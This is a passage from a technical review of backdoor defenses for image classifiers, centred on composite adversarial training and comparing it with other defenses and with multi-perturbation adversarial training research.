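| WaNet | 8.6%, 82.0% | 10.4%, 68.1% |
| Input-Aware, with a different trigger for each image | 21.1%, 74.2% | 10.4%, 85.0% |

Both repairs had mostly worked by the usual measure. The high second figures do not prove that a backdoor remained, because adversarial perturbations also fool networks that were never poisoned. Like an ordinary adversarial attack, this search computes a separate perturbation for each image. The necessary control is to run the same search on a clean network. The paper reports how clean networks respond to the original triggers, but not to this search.

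There is better evidence that the direction d matters inside a backdoored network. Moving the representations of 100 clean images along d raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. The network had not been repaired, so this experiment does not show how much of the mechanism survives a repair.

BAN and Neural Attention Distillation repair a network that has already learned the backdoor, whereas spatial adversarial training may prevent the network from learning it at all. If the network learns a different trigger, it is most likely a checkerboard damaged by the warps, which the network sees with the target label throughout training. The search for new worst-case warps should discourage the network from relying on the damaged version, but Gao and colleagues measured ASR only with the undamaged trigger. Testing the same networks with warped triggers would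 show whether they had learned the damaged one.

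## Composite adversarial training against unknown triggers

Someone who trains a network on scraped or purchased images does not know which trigger the dataset contains, if any. Using only one type of adversarial training is therefore risky, because L∞ training can strengthen a patch backdoor and spatial training leaves most whole-image backdoors in place. The defender can't try both and keep the network with the lower attack success rate, because measuring that rate requires the trigger.

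Gao and colleagues therefore proposed composite adversarial training (CAT), which warps every training image and then perturbs its pixel values within an L∞ bound. One risk was that the pixel perturbation would strengthen whatever remained of a patch trigger after the warp.

### The algorithm

The journal article gives the full procedure. For each training image x with label y, the trainer does the following:

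1. Find the most damaging warp: w* = argmax ℓ(f_θ(T(x, w)), y), with every entry of w within ε_s of γ. Here T(x, w) is the image warped by the flow field w, which has two numbers per pixel. The flow field γ leaves the image unchanged, and ε_s is the spatial budget.
2. Relax the warp by mixing in a random flow field τ with the same budget, w̃ = βw* + (1 − β)τ, and apply the result: x′ = T(x, w̃).
3. Find the most damaging pixel change to the warped image: δ* = argmax ℓ(f_θ(x′ + δ), y), with no entry of δ larger than the L∞ budget ε_l.
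4. Relax that change with random noise v, δ̃ = βδ* + (1 − β)v, and add it: x″ = x′ + δ̃.
5. Update the network with an ordinary gradient step on x″ and the original label.

The formula in step 4 differs from Equation (3) of the journal article, which reads x″ = x + δ̃ in this notation. That equation adds the pixel change to the original image and discards the warp. It is almost certainly a misprint, because the article introduces the step as a perturbation of x′ and reports that the trained networks lost their patch triggers. Training on the printed formula would resemble L∞ training at 4/255, which does not remove patch triggers, so an implementation of CAT based on the equation alone would probably fail against them.

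In the example of the frog with a checkerboard and the false label "bird", a spatial budget of 0.025 can shrink the difference between black and white squares from 255 brightness steps to about 10, if the budget is in coordinates from −1 to 1, as assumed earlier. An L∞ budget of 2/255 can then remove up to 4 of those 10 steps. Without the warp, it could remove only 4 of 255, so the warp lets the pixel search remove a much larger share of the contrast. The warp does little against a Blended trigger, so the defense then depends almost entirely on the pixel search.

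The order of the two searches probably matters. Bilinear resampling averages neighboring pixels, so a warp applied after the pixel change would partly cancel it wherever neighboring changes had opposite signs. Gao and colleagues do not test the reverse order.

### Two versions with different settings

The preprint and the journal article tested CAT with different budgets, attacks and poison rates, so their results are not interchangeable.

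| | Preprint, 2022 | Journal article, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ budget | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| Spatial budget | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Relaxation | None | β = 0.8 |
| Attacks on CIFAR-10 | Seven variants of BadNets, Label-Consistent, Blended and WaNet | The same four attacks, Trojan and SIG |
| Poison rate on CIFAR-10 | 1% for BadNets and Label-Consistent, 5% for Blended and WaNet | The same, with 1% for SIG and 0.2% for Trojan |
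| Other datasets | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 and ten ImageNet classes |

Relaxation slightly lowers the journal version's effective L∞ budget, to about 3.2/255 on average, still well above the preprint's 2/255.

Both versions use small budgets because each perturbation reduces clean accuracy. The preprint's L∞ budget is half the smallest one that Gao and colleagues tried with L∞ perturbations alone.

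### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The preprint gives exact figures for every attack. In these experiments, BadNets used dirty labels on CIFAR-10, and its "random" variant uses a 2×2 patch with a random pattern instead of a checkerboard. Each cell shows the ASR without a defense, then with CAT.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 3×3 | 100% → 2.60% | 99.72% → 1.61% |
| BadNets, 2×2 | 100% → 1.83% | 99.65% → 0.57% |
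| BadNets, random | 98.54% → 1.40% | 96.45% → 0.46% |
| Label-Consistent | 88.64% → 0.18% | 98.71% → 0.04% |
| Blended, Hello Kitty | 98.47% → 3.74% | 94.45% → 6.69% |
| Blended, random | 100% → 5.48% | 99.91% → 22.88% |
| WaNet | 95.04% → 1.82% | 96.03% → 5.94% |
| Average | 97.24% → 2.44% | 97.85% → 5.46% |

Average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.89% to 56.18% on CIFAR-100.

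At 81.60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, ordinary mistakes alone would produce an ASR of about 2%, so the average ASR of 2.44% is only slightly higher than expected without a working backdoor. Gao and colleagues again report one run per setting, but luck is unlikely to explain the overall result, because all seven CIFAR-10 networks ended with an ASR below 6% and clean accuracy between 80.71% and 82.20%.

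The Label-Consistent figures are lower than ordinary mistakes would produce, so the four-corner trigger seems to push images slightly away from the target class. These networks may therefore still respond to the trigger, but not in a way that helps the attacker.

CIFAR-100 has 99 wrong classes, so ordinary mistakes would land on the attacker's target class only about 0.4% of the time. The smaller patch triggers are close to this rate, while all three whole-image triggers are far above it. The random Blended trigger still worked on more than one image in five.

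One possible reason is that an L∞ budget of 2/255 is too small. Zhao and Wressnegger found that L∞ training began to weaken Blended and WaNet at 2/255 and suppressed them at 8/255, although they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a higher rate than Gao and colleagues used. The share of false labels in the target class may also matter. Poisoning 3% of CIFAR-100 with Blended added 1,500 falsely labeled images to a class with 500 real ones, while poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 added 2,500 to a class with 5,000. The experiments don't separate these explanations, but running CAT on CIFAR-100 with a larger L∞ budget and the same poison would.

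The journal article also reports that CAT compared well with other defenses against BadNets and Blended attacks at a 5% poison rate on the ten ImageNet classes.

### Which perturbations the combination needs

In the preprint, Gao and colleagues tested each half of CAT alone. L∞ training stopped Blended but not BadNets, and spatial training stopped BadNets but not Blended, so neither half was redundant.

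They then tried other combinations of perturbations. Combining spatial perturbations with either L2 or perceptual ones worked about as well as combining them with L∞ against all four attacks. L∞ plus perceptual stopped Blended and WaNet but failed against BadNets and Label-Consistent. Of the four types they tried, only spatial perturbations worked against patch triggers, while any of the other three could work against whole-image triggers.

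The experiments did not include a random warp followed by an adversarial pixel change. If a random warp worked well enough in this combination, the trainer could skip one of the two compute-intensive searches.

The journal article varied β instead. CAT also worked at 0.9 and 1.0 (no relaxation), but clean accuracy was slightly lower than at 0.8. The article's two-dimensional plots of the networks' internal representations show poisoned images forming a separate cluster in normally trained networks but not in CAT networks. This would be expected if CAT networks ignored the trigger, although such plots can distort distances.

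### Backdoors that CAT weakened but did not remove

In the journal article, CAT brought nearly every ASR on CIFAR-10 below 10%. The exception was SIG, the wave trigger, whose ASR fell sharply but stayed above 10%. BadNets also remained partly effective when the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the training set instead of 1%.

Both failures are unsurprising given the single-perturbation experiments. CAT's L∞ budget is 4/255, a third of the 12/255 needed to defend against SIG, and its spatial budget is below the 0.075 needed against dirty-label BadNets. If SIG's wave had a height of 20 brightness steps, as in Barni and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments, the pixel search could remove at most a fifth of it.

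Raising both budgets would be expensive, because L∞ training at 12/255 alone left clean accuracy at only about 78%.

The same reasoning suggests that a trigger designed to defeat CAT should have more contrast than the L∞ budget can cancel and change slowly enough from pixel to pixel that a small warp can't blur it. SIG has both properties to some degree, and a solid white 5×5 square on a black background has them more clearly. With a spatial budget of 0.05, or 0.8 pixels under the same assumption, a flow field could darken the square's edges but would leave 46% of its total brightness, compared with 22% for a 3×3 square. The pixel search could then lower each value by only 4 steps.

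Gao and colleagues tested CAT on checkerboards and random patches but not on solid squares, which are common in other papers. For example, *How to Train a Backdoor-Robust Model on a Poisoned Dataset* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a 3×3 white square as its BadNets trigger.

CAT may also fail against some faint triggers, such as the one in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that survived L∞ training.

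### Comparison with four other defenses

Gao and colleagues compared CAT with two methods that repair a finished network and two that change its training.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, because some of them may serve only the backdoor, and then trains the network a little more. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the network on clean images, guided by a second, "teacher" network. Both need images that the defender knows to be clean, typically about 5% of the training set (2,500 images for CIFAR-10), according to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026).

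Like CAT, DPSGD and anti-backdoor learning (ABL) use only the poisoned data. DPSGD, a method from privacy research, limits the size of each image's gradient and adds noise, so no single image can influence the network much. ABL treats images as poisoned if their loss drops unusually fast early in training, and later trains the network to unlearn them.

The table gives the preprint's averages over the seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with the highest ASR on each dataset.

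| Defense | Needs clean images | Clean accuracy | Average ASR | Worst ASR, CIFAR-10 | Worst ASR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.41% | 97.24% | 100% | 99.91% |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 92.17% | 79.00% | 99.92% | 93.63% |
| NAD | Yes | 88.20% | 7.77% | 18.62% | 66.89% |
| DPSGD | No | 70.74% | 75.51% | 99.92% | 99.87% |
| ABL | No | 80.48% | 61.16% | 98.83% | 85.95% |
| CAT | No | 81.60% | 2.44% | 5.48% | 22.88% |

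CAT had the lowest ASR against five of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10, but only three of the seven on CIFAR-100. Its advantage is consistency across attacks, which matters because a defender who can't identify the trigger has reason to care most about the worst case. ABL, for example, reduced the ASR of the random Blended trigger on CIFAR-100 to 0.08%, far below CAT's 22.88%, but left the Label-Consistent attack's ASR at 85.95%.

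NAD is CAT's closest competitor. On CIFAR-10 it kept 6.6 points more clean accuracy than CAT, but its ASR was about five points higher. A defender with a few thousand trusted images might well prefer that tradeoff. NAD is less attractive on CIFAR-100, where its average ASR rose to 20.80%, although its accuracy of 61.80% was 5.6 points above CAT's.

The fine-pruning comparison is less even than Gao and colleagues intended. They tried pruning from 5% to 95% of the neurons and kept the network whose clean accuracy was closest to CAT's. For most attacks, that network still had about 94% accuracy, so heavier pruning must have dropped accuracy far below CAT's. Fine-pruning probably does perform poorly, though. Pu and colleagues gave it 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and found an average ASR of 78.70% over a partly different set of attacks.

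ABL's result depends much more on the setting. Here is its ASR against BadNets on CIFAR-10 in four papers, including *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Test of ABL | Poison rate | ASR for BadNets |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 3×3 checkerboard | 1% | 94.28% |
| Pu and colleagues | 5% | 0.00% |
| Yin and colleagues | 10% | 6.94% |
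| Zhao and Wressnegger | 10% | 0.37% |

Zhao and Wressnegger offer an explanation. When they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets, the loss on poisoned images fell clearly faster than the loss on clean ones. At 1% the gap disappeared, so ABL had no difference to detect. Gao and colleagues also changed a loss threshold in ABL, which may have contributed.

CAT has the opposite weakness. It works at a 1% poison rate but struggles at 5% or 10%. The preprint therefore compared the two methods where CAT does best and ABL does worst, and ABL might well beat CAT on a heavily poisoned BadNets dataset. This matters for comparisons with current work because recent papers such as *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) use a 10% rate by default.

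### The cost in accuracy and computation

CAT more than triples the error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images, from 5.6% to 18.4%. Most of the loss seems to come from the spatial perturbation, since in the tests against the 3×3 checkerboard trigger, clean accuracy was 84.21% with spatial training alone and 81.28% with CAT at the same spatial budget.

Whether CAT is worth using depends on how much harm a backdoor could do. Suppose the dataset certainly contains one of the preprint's triggers, and one in a thousand of the images that the finished network classifies carries it. By a rough calculation, CAT would prevent about 95 attacker-chosen errors per 100,000 images and add about 12,800 ordinary ones, or 135 for each error prevented. That might be acceptable for a face-recognition lock, where one false acceptance can do great harm and a wrong rejection means a second try. It would not be acceptable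 for a photo-sorting program. If the dataset is probably clean, the trade-off is worse.

The loss would be easier to accept if CAT networks also resisted ordinary adversarial attacks. Their training probably gives them some resistance, but Gao and colleagues report only clean accuracy and ASR.

Training also takes much longer. With ten gradient steps in each search, CAT would need about 21 times as much computation as ordinary training, nearly twice as much as adversarial training with one perturbation. Zhao and Wressnegger name this extra computation as the drawback of CAT. Some newer defenses add far less. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports less than three minutes of extra work on CIFAR-10 after an initial network has been trained on the poisoned data.

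Abad and colleagues recommend that papers on backdoor defenses report execution time, averages and standard deviations over repeated runs, and the defense's effect without an attack. Gao and colleagues report none of these for CAT. The missing no-attack test is probably the least serious gap, since CAT's clean accuracy hardly varied between attacks. That test can matter a great deal for ABL. Yin and colleagues found that ABL lowered accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 from 88.28% to 66.84%, although Zhao and Wressnegger measured 91.26% after applying ABL to the same unpoisoned dataset.

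### Later work that cites CAT without testing it

No known later paper has used CAT as a baseline. Zhao and Wressnegger describe it but test only plain L∞ training and four other defenses. Pu and colleagues cite it and compare their method with seven others. Yin and colleagues cite it for the limits of adversarial training and the resulting loss of accuracy, then compare their method with four others. The amount of computation CAT requires and the apparent lack of public code may both have discouraged researchers from testing it.

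These three groups use adversarial perturbations mainly to find the poisoned images, and none of them needs clean data:

- A-ABL, from Zhao and Wressnegger, is the nearest relative of CAT. It replaces the warp with the filtering step described earlier, which removes most patch-triggered images, and leaves whole-image triggers to L∞ training at 8/255.
- AdvrBD, from Pu and colleagues, perturbs the training images and picks out some whose predictions change a lot, which are probably clean. It then trains a network to forget those and relearn the rest. The resulting network gets clean images wrong and poisoned ones "right", which separates the two groups.
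- AIBD, from Yin and colleagues, counts how many gradient steps it takes to change the prediction for each image. Poisoned images usually take more. The method gives the most stubborn images the label that the perturbed version receives, which was the true label for at least 40% of poisoned images in every attack they tried.

The table shows each method's average results on CIFAR-10, over the attacks in its own paper.

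| Method | Poison rate | Clean accuracy, before → after | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT (preprint) | 1% or 5% | 94.4% → 81.6% | 2.44% |
| A-ABL | Mostly 10% | Not given → 82.9% | 3.00% |
| AdvrBD | 5% | 87.1% → 85.1% | 0.53% |
| AIBD | 10% | 86.8% → 85.0% | 0.33% |

AdvrBD and AIBD lose about two points of accuracy, while CAT loses almost thirteen, but the undefended networks used for AdvrBD and AIBD were much less accurate, at least partly because Yin and colleagues trained them without the usual random crops and flips. The final accuracies differ by only three or four points, and nobody has measured how much accuracy AdvrBD or AIBD would keep in a network that started at 94%.

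A-ABL's accuracy is close to CAT's, so giving up the warp did not avoid the loss of accuracy from adversarial training, but it did help with heavy poisoning. A-ABL's highest ASR on CIFAR-10 was 6.88%, in tests that included BadNets at the 10% rate where CAT left part of the backdoor in place. A-ABL also needs only one adversarial search during its main training run, so it would take about half as much computation as CAT if both used ten-step searches and trained for equally long.

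## What mixing perturbation types does in ordinary adversarial training

CAT's main idea comes from research on whether one network can resist several kinds of test-time attack at once. These attacks perturb inputs and involve no poisoning. In their journal article, Gao and colleagues cite two of these papers but call their own motivation "totally different". The older results can still help a defender, because they show what is lost by mixing perturbation types and when the types interfere with each other.

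### Three ways to combine perturbations

Suppose a trainer has n types of perturbation, and B_k(x) is the set of images that type k can produce from image x. Worst-case training searches with every type and trains on whichever result has the highest loss:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over k of max over x′ ∈ B_k(xᵢ) of ℓ( f_θ(x′), yᵢ )

Average training uses all n results:

min over θ of Σᵢ (1/n) Σ_k max over x′ ∈ B_k(xᵢ) of ℓ( f_θ(x′), yᵢ )

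Composed training applies the perturbations to the same image, one on top of the other. For a warp w followed by a pixel change δ, the objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ max over w, δ of ℓ( f_θ(T(xᵢ, w) + δ), yᵢ )

CAT belongs to this third group, but it finds the warp first and then the pixel change, so it can miss the most damaging combination of the two.

Given a photograph of a frog, worst-case training trains the network on either a warped frog or one with altered pixel values. Average training uses both as separate images, while composed training applies both changes to the same image. Either change can be zero, so the composed set contains everything in the other two. At equal budgets and with perfect searches, the composed loss is at least as high as the worst-case loss, which is at least as high as the average loss. Composed training should also reduce clean accuracy the most.

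### L∞ perturbations with rotations and shifts

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proposed the worst-case and average rules and tested them on two perturbations similar to CAT's. One was an L∞ change of up to 4/255, and the other was the attack from Engstrom and colleagues, which rotates images by up to 30° and shifts them by up to three pixels. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

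| Training | Correct under both attacks | Average over the two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| L∞ only | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| Rotations and shifts only | 0.0% | 41.3% |
| Average rule | 65.2% | 73.0% |
| Worst-case rule | 65.7% | 72.4% |

Training on one type gave little or no protection against the other. The L∞ network classified 71.0% of images correctly under L∞ attack but only about 9% under rotations and shifts. The network trained on rotations and shifts scored about 83% under those perturbations and zero under L∞ attack. If the two goals did not interfere, a single network could classify 71.0% of images correctly under both attacks, so mixing lowered accuracy by at least five points. The half-point difference between the two rules is too small to be meaningful on 1,000 test images.

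Tramèr and Boneh then attacked the worst-case network with a composed perturbation. They used a fraction β of the spatial budget for a random rotation and shift, and a fraction 1 − β of the L∞ budget for a pixel change. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, and on MNIST from 83.8% to 62.6%, although neither part of the attack was at full strength. A network that resists two perturbations separately can therefore fail when they are combined, which is a reason to train on compositions.

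Both mixed networks also classified 100% of the training images correctly. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorized the images because they lacked features that survive both attacks. Such memorization would be worrying on poisoned data, since a network that can memorize its training set can also fit the false labels. However, memorizing individual poisoned images is different from learning the trigger, and CAT networks had a low ASR.

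### Why the goals can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that some of this loss is unavoidable in a simplified two-class problem. Each input has one pixel that strongly indicates the class and many others that each indicate it weakly. A small L∞ perturbation can reverse all the weak pixels together, so a classifier that resists it must rely on the strong one. A shift can move the strong pixel to any of N positions and hide it among the weak ones, so a classifier that resists shifts must ignore those positions. They show that, for every classifier, the average of the two error rates is at least

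1/2 − O(1/√N)

Guessing gives 1/2. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, prove a related result for random transformations. If the strong feature indicates the right class with probability p, and a classifier has accuracy s on transformed inputs, its accuracy under L∞ attack is at most

1 − s(1 − p)/p

When s = 90%, the ceiling is 40% for p = 0.6 and 90% for p = 0.9, so the conflict is severe only when the strong feature is unreliable. Real photographs are far more complicated than either model, and the proofs mainly show why a conflict is plausible.

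Kamath and colleagues trained the VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 with random rotations of up to 180° in either direction, L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, or both.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under L∞ attack | On rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| L∞ | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| L∞, then rotations | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Rotations, then L∞ | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
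| L∞ on rotated images | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| The same, with growing budgets | 65.0% | 36.0% | 61.4% |

Training in two stages failed because the second stage undid the first stage's gains. The last two rows show composed training, which used a random rotation instead of a worst-case warp. It gave the network some robustness of both kinds but greatly reduced clean accuracy. Kamath and colleagues recovered ten points of that accuracy by starting with smaller rotations and pixel changes and enlarging them during training.

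Gao and colleagues kept CAT's budgets fixed, so increasing them during training is an obvious thing to try. On poisoned data, this carries an extra risk because the network trains on nearly intact triggers while the warps are still small, and it might learn the backdoor before the budget is large enough to prevent it.

### The union of norm balls

A norm ball is the set of all perturbations within a given budget under one measure of size. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained networks to resist the L∞, L2 and L1 balls together, where L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. They found the two simple rules unreliable and proposed multi steepest descent (MSD). Worst-case training runs a complete search for each type and compares the final results, whereas MSD runs a single search. At each iteration,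 MSD tries an L∞ step, an L2 step and an L1 step from the current image, then continues from whichever result gives the highest loss.

The table gives the share of images that each network classified correctly under all the attacks.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 3.7% | 15.6% |
| Worst-case rule | 42.1% | 34.9% |
| Average rule | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 58.4% | 47.0% |

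The worst-case rule did better than the average rule on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10, so neither is a safe default. Both were sensitive to training settings. In Maini and colleagues' search, only 10% of the networks trained with the worst-case rule exceeded 40% accuracy, while about 40% of those trained with MSD exceeded 50%.

On CIFAR-10, MSD was only slightly less accurate than L∞ training alone. Its clean accuracy was 81.1% against 83.3%, and its accuracy under L∞ attack was 48.0% against 50.7%. These three perturbation types seem to mix more easily than pixel changes and large rotations. But MSD can't include warps without modification, because each of its steps adds a change to the pixel values and then shrinks the total change to fit a norm ball.

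The L1 budget on CIFAR-10 was 12, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That is large enough for a small patch, which makes it interesting for backdoor defense. Painting a 2×2 checkerboard over mid-gray changes 12 values by 0.5 each, an L1 distance of 6. A 3×3 checkerboard comes to 13.5, just over the budget. An L1 search could therefore add a small patch to a clean image of a frog while the image keeps its correct label. A small warp or a standard L∞ change can't do this. Gao and colleagues tested L∞ and L2 training on poisoned data but not L1.

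### Results from 2025 and 2026

Resistance to several types of perturbation is still hard to achieve. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. On average, they were 23.5 percentage points less accurate against the worst of several norms than against L∞ alone, and they were usually weakest against L1 attacks.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to one or more of several specialized networks. Its accuracy under L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together was only three to four points higher than that of MSD, a method from 2019. It scored 18.23% against MSD's 15.21% on CIFAR-100, and 39.65% against 35.84% on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

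Such figures are hard to compare across papers. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of its L∞ and L2 results, which is always at least as high as the share of images classified correctly under both attacks. *S2O* (2026) reports record union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets, one with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and a much easier one with a limit of 2/255.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, studied how training on one perturbation type affects robustness to others. They briefly fine-tuned an L∞-robust CIFAR-10 network on individual attacks from a set of 21 that also included elastic distortion, blur, fog and JPEG artifacts. Training on pixel-bounded perturbations improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training on most of the others reduced pixel-bounded robustness. The total change in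 robustness over all pairs was negative. Their own method trains on one type at a time and picks types more often if they have recently helped, which avoids running every search at every step.

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) prove that the gap between a network's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the network's raw output scores. They therefore penalize that movement during training, which CAT does not do. The penalty raised accuracy by 5.48% against the worst of three attacks: L2, recoloring, and the flow-field attack that Gao and colleagues adapted for spatial training.

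Composed training has had some success too. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, combined changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, and searched for the most damaging order and amounts. They report that the trained networks resisted each change alone and in any combination. *StyleAT* (2026), a defense for face recognition, uses the same order as CAT. It first makes visible edits to a face that mislead the network, then runs a short L∞ search on the edited image. The L∞ step did not reduce robustness to the visible edits alone, so the two parts of a composition don't always conflict.

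### Why backdoor defense may need smaller budgets

A network that resists test-time attacks must satisfy

f(x′) = y for every x′ ∈ B(x)

The attacker's abilities determine the size of B(x), and one damaging perturbation anywhere in it counts as a failure. Backdoor defense has a narrower goal, which concerns a single trigger T and images from outside the target class:

f(T(x)) ≠ y_target

Here the perturbations only have to stop the network from learning T. They must be large enough to spoil the trigger in the training images, but the network doesn't have to answer correctly under all of them. A warp of less than half a pixel is enough for a checkerboard, whereas Tramèr and Boneh had to defend against shifts of three pixels. CAT's small budgets are probably why the preprint version kept about 82% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while composed training with full rotations and 8/255 dropped to 54.6%,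 although the networks also differed. The SIG wave and heavy dirty-label poisoning both required larger budgets.

Robustness to adversarial perturbations is a poor guide to robustness against backdoors. Weng and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about half of the images correctly under L∞ attack, a respectable figure, but the sticker still triggered the backdoor almost every time.

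The conflict between L∞ and spatial training, which hurts test-time robustness, may help against patch triggers. In Tramèr and Boneh's simplified problem, L∞ training pushes a classifier toward relying on one strong, localized pixel, and spatial training pushes it away from that pixel. A patch trigger is also a strong, localized feature. Losing such a feature is a drawback in ordinary training, but a defender against backdoors wants the network to ignore the trigger.

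### The three rules on poisoned data

No known experiment compares worst-case, average and composed training on poisoned data. Gao and colleagues compared CAT with single perturbations and other composed pairs, but not with worst-case or average training. All three methods need both searches, so there is little computational reason to prefer one.

Average training would probably do badly against patches, because each poisoned image would produce two training images, one warped and one with altered pixel values. The second would still show a crisp checkerboard with the attacker's label in every pass through the data. Since as few as 75 poisoned images can be enough for a backdoor, halving the weight of the images with an intact patch would probably not stop it. Picking one perturbation type at random for each batch has the same flaw.

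Worst-case training is harder to predict. Once the network relies on the checkerboard, the warp raises the loss on a poisoned image more than the pixel change does, so worst-case training should choose the warp for that image and the pixel change for a Blended image. The trainer would then get the right perturbation for each trigger without knowing which one the dataset contains. But when the network stops relying on the checkerboard, the pixel change may raise the loss more, and the training images would again contain the intact trigger. Composed training avoids this because it always applies both changes to every poisoned image. Training all three ways on BadNets and Blended data, with budgets that give equal clean accuracy, would show whether that advantage is real.

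## Training on perturbations built to resemble triggers

A small warp can damage a patch trigger already in an image, but it can't add one to a clean image. Several defenses instead construct a perturbation that acts like a trigger and train the network to ignore it. Most of them start from a trained network and a set of images known to be clean, while spatial training uses only the poisoned dataset, so the two approaches suit different defenders.

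### Simulating the attack during training

The exception is a method from Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. It trains a network from scratch on the poisoned dataset and needs no clean images, so it competes directly with spatial training. For each batch of training images, the trainer does the following:

1. Split the batch at random into stand-in poison images and stand-in targets.
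2. Pick a false label for the targets, namely the most common class among the stand-in poison images.
3. Alter the stand-in poison images as an attacker would, so that training on them would push the network toward the false label.
4. Train on the whole batch with the labels from the dataset.

Each training batch contains a new simulated attack, and the target images keep their original labels. For patch triggers, the trainer pastes random patches onto images from random pairs of classes. If the same patch appears on both frogs and birds, each with its own label, it doesn't help the network tell the two classes apart.

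Geiping and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding a 4×4 trigger to the lower right corner of half the images in the target class (5% of the training set), without changing their labels. The trigger was either random colored noise or a Firefox logo. The results are averages over 20 runs, and clean accuracy is from the runs with the noise trigger.

| Patches used in training | Clean accuracy | ASR, noise trigger | ASR, logo trigger |
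|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.77% | 69.89% | 79.68% |
| Random noise | 92.00% | 29.77% | 66.06% |
| Large random noise | 88.91% | 33.87% | 54.45% |
| Optimized | 91.77% | 62.70% | 79.86% |
| Pieces of other images | 91.41% | 25.80% | 25.62% |

Noise patches helped much more against the noise trigger than against the logo, so the resemblance matters. Optimized patches barely helped, although they lengthened training from 17 minutes to six hours. Gao and colleagues found the reverse for warps and pixel changes, where worst-case perturbations worked better than random ones. Geiping and colleagues suspect that the objective or settings of their search were to blame. The search ran for only five steps and placed the patch at random.

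The method is an unsatisfactory defense against patches. Even after training with the best version, the trigger still worked on a quarter of images, compared with 3% after spatial training, though the spatial training test probably involved fewer poisoned images. The best version is also just CutMix with 16×16 pieces, which Gao and colleagues found inadequate against dirty-label BadNets. However, it lowered accuracy by only about half a point, compared with more than ten points for spatial training.

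The defense worked against faint poison. Against Witches' Brew, which targets a single chosen image, it cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 0% but also lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3%. It also worked against Hidden Trigger, a backdoor attack that makes a network respond to a patch without showing it the patch in training. In a test that retrained only the network's last layer, the attack's success rate fell from 55.6% to 3.3%. The main drawback was slower training. Training from scratch against Witches' Brew took over four hours instead of 16 minutes.

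### One perturbation for every image

Ordinary adversarial training finds a separate perturbation for each image, whereas a typical trigger is the same on every image. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, use this difference to repair a finished network. Their method, I-BAU, needs the network's parameters and some clean images, but not the poisoned data. It solves

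min over θ of max over δ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ ), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ C

The single perturbation δ must raise the average loss over all n clean images. Its L2 limit C is 10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing all 27 values in a 3×3 patch from black to white gives an L2 distance of only 5.2, so the search could add a whole patch trigger to a clean image of a frog while keeping the label "frog".

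Simply alternating between finding δ and updating the network gave erratic results over 20 runs. I-BAU instead updates the network with a gradient that has two parts, where H is the average loss above:

∇_θ H + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_δ H

The first part treats δ as fixed. The second accounts for how the δ found by the search would change as the network changes. At an exact maximum inside the limit, ∇_δ H is zero and the second part disappears, but a short search usually stops before reaching one.

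I-BAU lowered the ASR from 98.3% to 12.3% for BadNets and from 99.8% to 13.0% for Blended, with 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and 5,000 clean images for the repair. Clean accuracy fell by about two points, from 85%. Zeng and colleagues treat 10% as the chance level, which suggests that they include images from the target class in the ASR, so the backdoor probably accounts for only a few points of what remains. They also report each CIFAR-10 result at the point in the repair where accuracy had fallen as much as it did under the best competing defense. A real defender could not choose that point, because ranking the competing defenses requires the trigger.

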